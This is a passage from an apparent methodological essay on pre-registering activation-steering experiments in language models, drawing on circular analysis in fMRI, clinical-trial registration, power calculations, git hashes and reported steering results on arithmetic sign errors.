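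A similar error could make a steering vector look more selective than it is. Suppose an experimenter picks the setting that most increases refusals of harmful requests, then uses the same responses to compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests. Picking the highest result favors settings that scored well partly by luck, which inflates the refusal rate for harmful requests but not for harmless ones.

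Circular analysis was common in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008 and found that 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that these papers were wrong, since the main claim may not have depended on the circular analysis and the distortion may have been small.

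The remedies in brain imaging resemble the procedures for choosing a steering layer. Researchers can test every voxel and correct for the number of tests, select a region on one set of data and test it on another, or define the region by anatomy, which is like steering at a default layer.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, looked for the same error in reported correlations between brain activity and traits such as anxiety. Measurement error limits how strong such a correlation should appear:

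observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how well repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues generously assumed reliabilities of 0.8 for personality tests and 0.7 for fMRI, so even a perfect relationship should produce a measured correlation of only about 0.75. Many of the 274 correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region.

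Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had selected their voxels and got answers for 53 of the articles. In 28 of them, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the trait, then used the same data to calculate the correlation they reported for those voxels.

Other researchers disputed parts of this account. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. To pass a two-sided test at the 0.001 level, a correlation must reach 0.80 with 13 participants but only 0.32 with 100. Every voxel that passes in the smaller study therefore shows a very high correlation, whatever the true value. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, called the argument overstated and objected to the demand that researchers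 retract or restate their results. In another reply, researchers used the survey's data to estimate that the inflation averaged only about 0.12.

Double dipping is often harder to notice than in these examples. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an early study whose authors openly said they chose the time windows after inspecting the recorded waves. More often, researchers go back and forth between plots and tests for months and lose track of which came first.

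*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find that a treatment has no average effect on a group of neurons, so they divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active. But some were in the quiet group only because one reading happened to be low, and their next reading would probably have been higher even without the treatment. A steering experimenter could make the same mistake by sampling one unsteered response per prompt, keeping only the prompts that the model did not refuse, and counting every refusal under steering as an effect of the vector.

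### Registration and the share of positive results

Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study does not allow causal conclusions.

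The share of trials that used a placebo was similar in both periods, at 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain the decline. A change in outcomes may explain part of it, because a drug may change blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries more easily than it prevents deaths. Roughly sorted, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured outcomes like these, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But this change cannot explain most of the decline, because among trials whose primary outcome was deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, 7 of 14 earlier trials found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

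The strongest evidence that registration mattered comes from outcomes other than the primary one. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved one of these other cardiovascular measures. Almost half of the later trials could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose an outcome after seeing the results. Switching outcomes could have produced much of the difference between the two periods, although this doesn't prove that the earlier researchers did it. Seven of the earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

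Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) similarly compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of registration either, because researchers choose which format to use. They may prefer a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, since the journal will publish a negative result. Registered reports also include many more replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding. The format also combines a fixed plan with a promise of publication, and that promise alone would bring more negative results into print.

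Storing a plan in git only fixes the plan, so a steering team that does this should not expect a drop as large as the one from 96% to 44%. Binney and colleagues also cite evidence that a bias towards positive findings can persist in pre-registered studies.

### Proposals for machine learning

Psychologists can use an R package to turn text into numbers with language models such as BERT. Its documentation recommends pre-registering the layers used, the way of combining them and any change of random seed. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and the larger one 24, and users can combine several by taking their mean, minimum or maximum. The documentation describes this flexibility as a source of researcher degrees of freedom. The advice is about reading activations rather than steering with them, but the risk of choosing a layer by its results is the same.

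van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made the case for natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. They searched its main archive and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration. Their proposed form asks for the hypotheses, the parameter settings, the division of the data and the planned analysis. For studies of a system's errors, it also asks what kinds of error the researchers expect, which makes it easier to see later which findings were a surprise. They encouraged NLP journals to offer registered reports, as they knew of none that did.

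Some machine learning researchers had already tried reviewing plans before results. ICCV, a computer vision conference, hosted a workshop on pre-registration in 2019, and NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, hosted one in 2020 and another in 2021. Both NeurIPS workshops published proceedings, but Søgaard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they saw no sign the workshops had changed general practice.

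*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering in two stages. Researchers first record the question, the outcome to predict, the data split, the metric and the baselines, before training any model. They then develop models freely on the training and validation data, and register again before opening the test set. Steering experiments could follow almost the same sequence, with the layer and dose sweep between the two registrations.

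Hofman and colleagues also had machine learning researchers use the form in a practice exercise and interviewed them about it. Several might have produced biased estimates without the procedure. The exercise provides useful evidence about how the form works, but it had no comparison group.

Vaccaro extended pre-registration to experiments that treat language models as participants, for example to see whether they share human biases. Vaccaro tested for anchoring, a bias in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number, in 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that showed anchoring and presented them as evidence that the effect is general.

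On Vaccaro's form, researchers report exact model versions, the full text of prompts and the rules for excluding responses. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. There is nothing wrong with testing fifteen prompts before choosing one, but readers need to know about all of them.

### Cheap reruns, existing data and held-out tests

Psychologists have to recruit and pay participants, which limits how many versions of an experiment they can try. Another run with a language model may cost a few cents. Vaccaro argues that registration is still worthwhile for such experiments, because the low cost makes it easy to search through many versions without leaving a trace. She points to reviews of published studies, where registration is widely accepted even though reanalysis costs almost nothing. Some researchers, by contrast, consider registration pointless for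 language model experiments because anyone can run them again.

Rerunning the published code shows whether the reported setting gives the reported score, but not how many other settings the team tried. A sceptical reader could run a new sweep or use new prompts, though Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will. With registration, the people who already know the experiment's history do this work.

The timing of a registration also means less when the data already exist. Søgaard and colleagues note that a clinical trial has a clear deadline for registration, which is before the first patient is treated. Most NLP papers reuse public datasets, so nobody can prove that the researchers had not seen the results before registering. Steering experiments fall between these two cases. The prompts may be public, but the steered responses do not exist until someone runs the model, which can take minutes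 and need not leave any record. Researchers could restore a clear deadline by writing new prompts after registering.

Machine learning researchers also routinely test their models on held-out data, a safeguard that psychologists often lack. Hofman and colleagues point out that this safeguard fails if a researcher sees a disappointing test score, adjusts the model and tests it again.

Researchers can also choose a flattering question even when they use a held-out test. Hofman and colleagues discuss a study on predicting how often people would share a social media post. A model could predict whether a post would get at least ten shares with nearly 100% accuracy, largely because very few posts did. When the task was to predict the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Both results can replicate on new data, so only a record of the original question would show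 whether the researchers had switched to the easier one.

### The case against registration

The most common objection is the extra work. When Binney and colleagues surveyed 47 neuropsychologists, 23 named general barriers to open research practices, and 9 of those 23 mentioned time and effort. Only one of 62 registered reports that *Cortex* accepted from 2018 to 2022 studied patients with neurological or similar conditions, compared with nearly half of its ordinary papers. The format evidently suits some fields badly, but steering researchers don't share neuropsychologists' difficulty in finding patients. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say pre-registration adds little work in their experience, although a registered report may require more. Vaccaro accepts that a fixed plan may commit researchers to an analysis they later consider inferior. They can still change the plan if they disclose and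 explain the change.

Registration might also slow down exploration. Søgaard and colleagues present their discussion as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one of whom is sceptical of registration. The sceptic cites an exploratory study of how multilingual BERT transfers knowledge between languages. Transfer worked best between languages with similar structures, and the sceptic doubts that anyone could have known in advance which comparisons would matter. The usual reply is that exploratory work does not need to be registered, only labelled as exploratory. The sceptic answers that if registration becomes prestigious, supervisors will push their students towards safe, predictable studies. This concern about rewards is fair, and labelling alone does not address it. Interpretability may be particularly vulnerable to this problem, since researchers are still working out which questions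 to ask.

Some research has no hypothesis to register. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) report a panel discussion in which Miriah Meyer argued that registration could impose the values of hypothesis testing on design work, where the goal changes as the work proceeds. Besançon and colleagues accept that registration suits such work poorly but recommend it for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks. A test of whether a steering vector reduces sycophancy is a controlled experiment.

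Besançon and colleagues also registered a small analysis of their own, in which a language model summarized the panel, and included the exact prompts. They later had to add a sentence to one prompt, and they disclosed the change. Registration made this change visible, but it did not ensure a good result. They judged the summary "clearly insufficient" because it left out important arguments.

A more serious objection is that researchers can run the experiment privately and register it afterwards. Søgaard and colleagues imagine the ancient physician Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers. He could use one soldier to find a promising hypothesis and register it before examining the other nine, who would then provide a fair test. If he instead examined all ten and registered only what he had already found, the registration would be worthless.

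Private runs are an even greater problem in steering. A psychologist who pilots a study on 30 people still does not know what the next 30 will do, but if a model always picks its most probable token, a private run on the test prompts gives almost exactly the same result as the registered run. Vaccaro's form asks researchers to confirm that they have not yet collected data and to disclose their pilot runs. She acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. A stronger protection is to have someone outside the team write the test prompts and release them only after registration. The team could still misreport its results, but it could not tune the layer and dose to the test prompts before registering.

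## What a registered steering study fixes in advance

A registration restricts only the choices it specifies. If a plan names the steering vector but not the dose, the experimenter can try ten doses on the test prompts, report the best one, and still have followed the plan. Outsiders also need a way to check that the plan came before the results.

In a hypothetical study, a team wants a 32-layer model to correct false claims in users' questions more often. For example, if a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school, the model should point out that he didn't. The team has 200 discovery prompts of this kind and 400 held-out prompts that nobody has yet run through the model.

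### Exploring before the freeze

During exploration, the team can use the discovery prompts however it likes, as long as it keeps count of what it tries and leaves the held-out prompts alone. It sweeps all 32 layers at 5 doses, reads the responses, rewrites the judge model's instructions and drops two other vectors. The best coherent setting is layer 14 with a dose of 6% of the activation norm, which raises the correction rate from 40% to 55%.

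Researchers can also register before this stage, as in the two-stage form that Hofman and colleagues propose. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), which concerns whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, fixed the data, the candidate settings and the criteria for choosing among them before its pilot. After the pilot, it fixed the settings for the confirmatory test, using a program to read them directly from the pilot's results. A steering team that did this could not change its selection rule after seeing the sweep. The first registration is optional because the held-out test is unbiased with or without it.

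The frozen choice may not be the best one. In a study of sign errors in mathematics, Agarwal and colleagues froze the target layers for each model before running any intervention. For Phi-4, they chose layers 37 and 39. When they later pooled the discovery and held-out data, layer 34 also stood out, but they kept it out of the frozen set. Adding it then would have meant testing a new hypothesis on the data that had suggested it.

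### The written plan

The team then writes down every choice that could change the result.

| Item | Entry in the invented registration |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Steering makes the model correct false claims more often |
| Vector recipe | Average difference over 150 pairs of texts, last token, scaled to length 1 |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 14 of 32, counting from 1 |
| Dose | 6% of the median activation norm on the discovery prompts, or 3.0 units, at every token |
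| Prompts | The 400 held-out prompts, one steered and one unsteered response each |
| Text generation | Most probable token at each step, up to 300 tokens |
| Exclusions | None; if the judge's verdict is unreadable, a person who does not know the condition scores the response |
| Metric | Correction rate with steering minus correction rate without it |
| Controls | 50 random directions of length 1 from a stated seed, at the same layer and dose |
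| Coherence floor | The judge rates at least 95% of steered responses coherent |
| Secondary measure | How often the model "corrects" 100 true claims, with no bearing on the verdict |
| Predicted size | A rise of 8 to 15 points |

The whole test takes 21,000 responses, 20,000 of them for the random directions. The secondary measure follows Agarwal and colleagues, who also ran every intervention on solutions that were already correct. This check is needed because a vector that makes the model dispute everything would also raise the correction rate.

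The rule for unreadable verdicts matters because such cases can change a result considerably. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of writing a caveat, such as "unconfirmed", so that it survives when a language model compresses a note. The judge model tended to produce malformed output when a compressed note contained two signs of the caveat, and the scoring program counted each of these cases as a lost caveat. The error affected 6% of trials and made one way of writing the caveat look 9.3 points better than the other. After Kwon fixed it and reran the same design, the difference was 4.0 points.

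### How large an effect the study can detect

Each held-out prompt gives a pair of responses. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the steered response corrects the false claim, and c the share in which only the unsteered one does. The effect is b − c, and its standard error over n prompts is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If 30% of the pairs change outcome, b + c is 0.30. When the effect is small, the squared term hardly matters, so the standard error with 400 prompts is √(0.30 / 400), or about 2.7 percentage points.

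The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.4 points, to either side of the measured effect. A measured rise therefore has to exceed 5.4 points to be significant. If the true effect were exactly 5.4 points, the study would find a significant rise only half the time. To make that chance 80%, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.74 ≈ 7.7 points

The study has 80% power to detect an effect of about 7.7 points. That figure depends on the share of pairs that change outcome, and would be 4.4 points if the share were only 10% and 9.9 if it were 50%. The team can estimate this share from the discovery prompts. Detecting an effect half as large with the same power would require four times as many prompts, or 1,600.

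The team should not plan around the 15-point rise it saw during exploration. That was the largest rise among 160 settings, measured on 200 prompts with a standard error of 3.9 points. If all the settings worked equally well and their noise was independent, luck would account for about 10 of the 15 points. The held-out test would detect the remaining 5-point rise less than half the time.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, registered similar calculations for a study of which internal information a model's refusals depend on. With 100 requests, the study could reliably detect changes in the refusal rate of 14 points or more. Removing one direction from the activations raised the rate by 12 points more than removing random directions did, with an interval from 6 to 19. This result was significant despite being below 14 points, because 14 was the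 planning figure, like the 7.7 in the invented study, and not the threshold for significance.

For another comparison, Reblitz-Richardson had 42 matched pairs of requests, but needed about 140 to settle the question, according to the registered power table. The interval included zero, as expected from the table. Readers can therefore tell that the study was too small to answer the question and won't mistake the result for evidence of no difference.

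### Predicting a range

Most steering hypotheses predict only whether a rate will rise or fall. With enough prompts, a rise of 1 point would confirm a prediction that the rate will rise. A hypothesis that predicts a range for the size of the change is easier to refute.

In Kwon's first experiment, models kept a caveat about 16 points more often when it was in a labelled field than when it was in brackets. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and committed them to a public repository, along with a prediction and a decision rule, before testing models on any of them. Under the rule, the size prediction would fail if the average difference fell outside 8 to 25 points, regardless of statistical significance. The difference was 15.6 points, with an interval from 11.4 to 20.0.

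Kwon's range was generous, since an effect about half the size of the original would have passed. The invented registration uses a narrower range of 8 to 15 points. The upper end is the rise on the discovery prompts, which selection has probably inflated, and the lower end is the smallest rise the team considers worth claiming. A rise of 25 points would be significant but would count against the prediction, and the team would have to check whether the judge was counting something other than corrections.

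### Wording for each result

The decision rule says which results count as success, failure or inconclusive. The team also drafts the sentence it will publish in each case.

| Verdict | Rule | What the team may write |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The 95% interval is entirely above 0, at most 1 of the 50 random directions raises the rate as much, and the responses meet the coherence floor | "At layer 14 and a dose of 6%, the vector raised the correction rate on new prompts by 9.0 points (3.8 to 14.2)." |
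| Failure | The interval is entirely below 8 points, or at least 10 random directions raise the rate as much, or the responses miss the coherence floor | "The vector did not pass the registered test at layer 14 and a dose of 6%", followed by the reason |
| Inconclusive | Any other result | "The study could not determine whether the vector raises the correction rate at this setting." |

The 9-point rise in the table would come from 76 prompts on which only the steered response corrected the claim and 40 on which only the unsteered response did. If at most one random direction produces a rise at least as large, the p-value for that comparison is at most 2/51, or 0.04. Success requires meeting this condition and the coherence floor as well, so its probability is somewhat lower than the 80% power for the interval alone.

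The rules for success and failure can overlap. If only 10% of pairs changed outcome, a 4-point rise would have an interval from about 1 to 7, which is entirely above 0 and entirely below 8. The team therefore has to register which verdict takes precedence. Here, failure does, because the team has said that a rise of less than 8 points isn't worth claiming.

If the test succeeds, the team may not claim that layer 14 is the best layer or that other doses would work too. If it fails, the team may not claim that the vector does nothing, because a different dose might work. A measured rise of 4 points would normally be inconclusive, with an interval from about −1 to 9, and the team may not call it a trend towards success. It also may not keep adding prompts until the interval excludes zero, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Kwon's registration ruled this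 out by allowing only one run with a fixed number of repetitions.

Writing the conclusion for each possible result in advance makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing one. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained small networks on simulated fluid flow and tested whether moving their internal state along certain directions changed specific properties of the output. In one study, the design would pass if it worked in at least 4 of 5 training runs, count as partly supported at 3, and fail at 2 or fewer. The conclusion prepared for 3 was that it worked "in most, but not reliably in all, training runs". Reblitz-Richardson also wrote interpretations of both possible results in advance, and in one registration called the null result the more publishable one.

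### What a vague plan leaves open

Suppose the team had instead registered "a moderate dose at a middle layer". Layers 12 to 18 and doses of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10% would all fit that description, which makes 35 settings. If the settings were independent, a useless vector would have a 59% chance of producing a significant rise in at least one of them, and the largest rise among the 35 would average almost 6 points. Real settings share much of their noise, so the actual figures would be lower. But the team could still run the whole search on the held-out prompts, report one setting, and truthfully say it had followed its registration.

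Even "6% of the activation norm at layer 14" is ambiguous. The norm could be the median over many tokens or each token's own norm. Layer numbering could start at 0 or 1. The team could steer every token or only those in the response, a choice that made a large difference for Herbster and colleagues. Registering the code along with the document settles most of these questions, because the code has to implement a specific choice.

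### Commits, hashes and public dates

The team now freezes the document, the vector and the analysis code so that others can detect any change. It first saves them in git as a commit, a snapshot of the files with a date and an identifier. The identifier depends on the contents and on the previous commit, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing the identifiers of all later ones. But the date comes from the author's computer, and an author can rebuild the whole history before publishing it, so the order of commits is good evidence only once someone else has a copy.

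A commit also records only the files saved in it. If someone edits the script and runs it without committing the edit, the log points to the wrong code. Programmers call a folder with uncommitted changes "dirty". *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026), a study of quantum computing software, records at each freeze whether the folder was dirty, the version of every software library, and the earlier freeze that the new one replaces.

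A SHA-256 hash is a fingerprint of a file, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The team can therefore publish the hash of its test prompts without revealing them. One hash can also cover many files. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, the protocol lists the hash of each frozen file, so the hash of the protocol covers them all.

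A hash shows that a file has changed but not how much. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, comes with 15 registration documents and their hashes. The reviewers' copies had a placeholder instead of the author's name, so six documents failed the hash check even though only the author line differed. A changed dose would have produced the same failure message, so readers need the original files to tell a changed dose from a changed name.

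A hash is also stronger evidence if it is kept somewhere the researchers can't edit. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes registrations that store the hash in the file's own header, with an automatic check that recomputes it at every commit. The check catches accidental edits, but someone who deliberately rewrites the plan can update the hash at the same time.

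A public registry such as the Open Science Framework solves this problem and records the date independently. Researchers can use one without publishing everything. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) registered its plan there but kept its development repository private, because publishing the test questions it contains could put them in the training data of future models. Reviewers can ask for the repository and compare it with the published hash.

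### A freeze time that only the authors can check

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, report four pre-registered studies of the prompts, token limits and other settings around a language model. They give precise freeze times, such as 30 September 2026 at 06:53:11 UTC for the first study, and publish the hashes of their plans. But for the earlier studies, the only record of the freeze time is in their private repository.

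A reader who obtains one of those plans can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, the plan has not changed since the hash was published, but it may not have existed on 30 September. Someone could write a plan after seeing the results, set the computer's clock back, commit the plan and publish its hash, and the hashes would still match. Nothing suggests that Xu and Chen did this, but readers have to take their word for the date. Posting the 64-character hash in a public, dated place before the test would have removed the doubt.

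Xu and Chen registered the plan for their fourth study on the Open Science Framework, so readers can check when it was registered. The public date does not show that they followed the plan. They were supposed to commit hashes of the exact prompts before the first run on replication data, but they did not. A review after the study led them to record the omission as a deviation, and they now treat all of that study's results as descriptive.

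### Opening the held-out data once

The team could still open the held-out prompts too early by mistake. Modgil prevented this in the second and third studies by making the data-loading code stop with an error unless the frozen evaluation script had set a flag and the registration was committed to the repository and unmodified. Modgil also committed the hash of every trained network beforehand, so that nobody could swap in a better one after the test. A steering team can likewise commit the hash of its vector file.

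This kind of lock guards against looking at the prompts by accident, but it can't prove to an outsider that nobody looked, because the researcher who wrote it can also remove it. An outsider can be sure of that only if the prompts come from outside the team after registration.

Xu and Chen keep a numbered log of every contact with held-out material, including mistakes. One entry records that they uploaded lists of hashes to an AI service. Some of the hashes came from requests that contained the correct answer, so anyone who knew the rest of the request could have found the answer by trying each possibility until the hash matched. They excluded the seven affected items. A steering study that publishes a separate hash for each test item and its answer could expose answers in the same way, so the team should hash the whole file instead.

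The team should rehearse the evaluation script on discovery prompts, because a crash during the real test would make it unclear whether the team may run the script again. Modgil rehearsed the first study's script this way. Once the script has run on the held-out prompts, the team can't use them for another confirmatory test of this vector. After the third study, Modgil wanted to know whether one network would still have passed without a particular correction step, and used exploration data to find out so as not to open the test set a second time.

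### Amendments and later analyses

Plans often need changes, and these do little harm if made before there are results that could influence them. Modgil amended the first registration seven minutes after committing it, following two short trial runs and before evaluating any model. The amendment limited one rule to the types of model it could sensibly apply to.

An analysis amended after registration gives weaker evidence than one fixed in advance. Reblitz-Richardson recorded changes to the analysis as dated amendments and committed each one before running the new calculation. This shows that the new result did not influence the choice of method, but the earlier result that prompted the change may have, so Reblitz-Richardson calls these changes post hoc.

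The original plan should stay visible next to any amendment. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, an automatic check keeps the registered list at 23 model versions, so that nobody can quietly edit the plan to match the models the researchers ran. Modgil also left in a line that still called two of the registrations drafts, because correcting it would have changed the frozen files.

In its paper, the team reports the registered result first, whatever it is, along with the secondary measure and every deviation from the registered plan. It then labels everything else. Modgil marks each result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. Even a new analysis of the held-out responses counts as post hoc.

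### One confirmatory test for each exploratory finding

Suppose the team notices afterwards that the vector worked much better on history questions than on the others. The difference may be real, or history may stand out among a dozen topics by chance. The team can't test this on the same 400 prompts, because it found the difference in them.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, a study of how small models repair faulty programs, İşcan (2026) treated an unplanned finding only as a reason for a new hypothesis. Under a single-promotion rule, İşcan promoted each finding once to a new set of registered tests, generated fresh outputs with new random seeds, and excluded the outputs that had suggested the finding. The limit matters because a nonexistent effect would have a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts at the usual 5% level. A team that promotes several findings together also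 has to correct for their number.

İşcan reused the same programming tasks and so claims confirmation only on fresh outputs, not on new tasks. A steering study needs new prompts as well as new outputs. If the model always picks the most probable token, a new seed gives the same responses. If it samples, new seeds reduce the effect of chance in the sampling but not in the choice of prompts. The invented team would therefore write 400 new history questions and register the same layer, dose and decision rule for them.

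A strict single-promotion rule would also make researchers drop some real effects. With 80% power, one in five real effects of the planned size will fail to reach significance. A larger second study seems reasonable after an inconclusive result, as long as the team registers it separately and reports both studies.

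## What registered interpretability studies have found

Agarwal and colleagues registered a test of whether knowing where a model makes a decision is enough to change that decision. They studied sign errors, in which a model gets the arithmetic right but writes a plus for a minus or vice versa. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 on one problem because it wrote one wrong sign halfway through.

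They collected sign errors and correct solutions from five models on two tasks. One was computing the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix, a number found by adding and subtracting products of the matrix's entries. The other was integration by parts, a calculus method in which every step introduces a new minus sign.

### Steering wrong signs in five models

For each case, Agarwal and colleagues replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign. They measured the lead, meaning the logit difference in favour of the sign the model had written. In 70 to 100% of errors with a clear lead, depending on the model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers.

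They then steered at two late layers of each model, using a direction d of length 1 that separates minus from plus:

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

A dose of 1 removes the part of the activation that lies along d. Doses of 2 and 3 push that part past zero. The size of the change therefore depends on how much of d the activation already contains, whereas h + αv adds the same amount every time. An error "flips" if the other sign becomes the leading one.

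The table shows how many errors flipped at dose 3, counting only errors in which the model had written a minus. The study's 1,000 discovery cases and 2,253 held-out cases also included correct solutions and errors with a plus.

| Model | Determinants, discovery | Determinants, held-out | Integration, discovery | Integration, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 16 of 43 (37%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
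| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 of 14 (36%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not run | 42 of 121 (35%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 23 of 71 (32%) | 39 of 114 (34%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 1 of 51 (2%) | 5 of 122 (4%) | 1 of 40 (3%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

On the held-out integration problems, steering flipped 13 of 14 errors on Llama and about 4% on Phi. With only 14 cases, Llama's rate has a wide 95% interval, from about 69 to 99%. Adding the 12 discovery cases lowers the rate to 21 of 26, or 81%. A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of the table's 923 discovery and held-out cases, so a general disturbance can't explain the flips.

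In six of the nine comparisons possible from the table, the flip rate was higher on the held-out data than on the discovery data. Selection bias would produce the opposite pattern, but there was little reason to expect such bias here, because Agarwal and colleagues chose the layers by how much each contributed to the written sign, not by how many errors flipped when they steered there.

Nine of the 42 flips on Llama's determinants were not repairs, because the original sign was correct. In the pooled determinant data, the same dose also changed correct solutions, turning 131 of Llama's 138 correct minuses into pluses and leaving all 72 correct pluses unchanged. The vector removes minuses whether or not they are mistakes. On Mistral, it also made 42 of 53 correct pluses wrong.

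These results are for one token in a replayed solution. When the models wrote freely at high doses, they often failed to reach a readable final answer, so Agarwal and colleagues could not score complete solutions at scale.

Phi's low rate is also specific to the dose used. On determinants in the discovery data, the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits in Phi, at least twice the lead in any other model. In an exploratory test on discovery data, a dose of 12 at a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and the same dose at another layer flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. Phi responds to the direction, but only at a dose so strong that Agarwal and colleagues describe it as overpowering the model rather than controlling it.

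### Which steering results had a frozen dose

Agarwal and colleagues committed six registration documents between 31 August and 15 September 2026, one for each model and a second for Llama's integration problems. Appendix I of their paper lists the criteria and results. Some of the steering predictions were stricter than others.

| Model | Steering criterion | Held-out result at dose 3 | Status |
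|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | At least 5% flip at dose 3 | 18 of 66 (27%) | Confirmatory |
| Mistral | At dose 3, at least 20% flip on determinants and 40% on integration | 46 of 80 (58%) on determinants | Confirmatory |
| Phi | At most 10% flip, with no dose named | 6 of 145 (4%) | Confirmatory |
| Qwen | The lead falls at every dose, and further at higher doses | 6 of 25 (24%) | Confirmatory for the lead, with no required flip rate |
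| Llama, determinants | The lead falls, and further at higher doses | 71 of 163 (44%) | Exploratory |
| Llama, integration | In the separate document | 13 of 14 (93%) | Criterion not printed in the appendix |

The frozen pass criteria for Gemma and Mistral thus included dose 3. Phi's steering criterion, as printed in the appendix, includes no dose, although a separate criterion for removing the direction at a single layer sets its 10% limit at dose 3. Under the registration for Qwen, a falling lead would have counted as a success even if no sign had flipped. There was no steering file for Llama's determinants at the time of the freeze, and Agarwal and colleagues label the later steering test exploratory.

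The most striking figure in the abstract, 13 of 14, comes from Llama's integration document and is not one of the 29 predictions in the main count. Of that document's 12 criteria, 11 were met, but Appendix I does not print the criteria. A reader would need to check the document in the public repository to see whether a flip rate at dose 3 was among them.

The percentages here differ from those in the first table, though the flips come from the same runs. For most models, the registered rule counts errors with a plus as well as a minus, and it excludes cases where the written sign was not ahead before steering. For Mistral's determinants, that makes the flip rate 58% instead of 34%. Both denominators are defensible, so there is good reason to choose one in advance.

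Agarwal and colleagues report that 23 of 29 registered predictions succeeded, or 22 of 28 without the exploratory steering test on Llama. The predictions are not independent trials, since several use the same cases, and the researchers set the pass marks in the later documents using lessons from the earlier models.

### Gemma's four near misses

Four of the six misses came from Gemma. Agarwal and colleagues attribute these four to the frozen scoring sites. They report that they froze layers 55 and 58, and still scored those layers after the held-out data showed the strongest effects at layers 58 and 60.

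That explanation fits only one of the four misses well:

- At least half of the errors were supposed to peak at layer 55 or later, but only 43% did on determinants and 40% on integration. Moving the cut-off to layer 58 could only have lowered these shares. The problem was a cut-off about 90% of the way through the model, when the other models had one at about 76%.
- Layers 55 and 58 were both supposed to push towards the written sign. Layer 58 pushed against it on average, and layer 58 is in both the frozen pair and the supposedly better pair.
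- Cases with a minus were supposed to lie lower along the sign direction than cases with a plus. The order was reversed at layers 58 and 60, the very layers that were supposed to work better.
- Removing the contributions of the chosen layers together was supposed to lower the lead by at least 1.5 logits on average. It lowered it by 1.2. Better layers might well have made the difference here.

The paper is also inconsistent about which layers were frozen. Its steering appendix lists layers 58 and 60 as Gemma's frozen pair and reports steering at those layers. That run flipped 17 minuses and one plus, which matches the 18 flips in the registered scorecard, so both appendices seem to describe the same run. If the frozen pair was instead 55 and 58, the only successful prediction for Gemma used an unregistered layer. The original commit should show which appendix is right.

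Agarwal and colleagues counted one miss for Qwen. The registered separation between minus and plus cases appeared at layer 79 but was reversed at layers 75 and 78, which the plan had named.

### Steering a model of fluid flow

Modgil asked a similar question about small networks trained on simulated fluid flow. Each network compresses a picture of the flow into an internal state, and its decoder can redraw the flow from that state. Only the third of Modgil's three registered studies involves steering.

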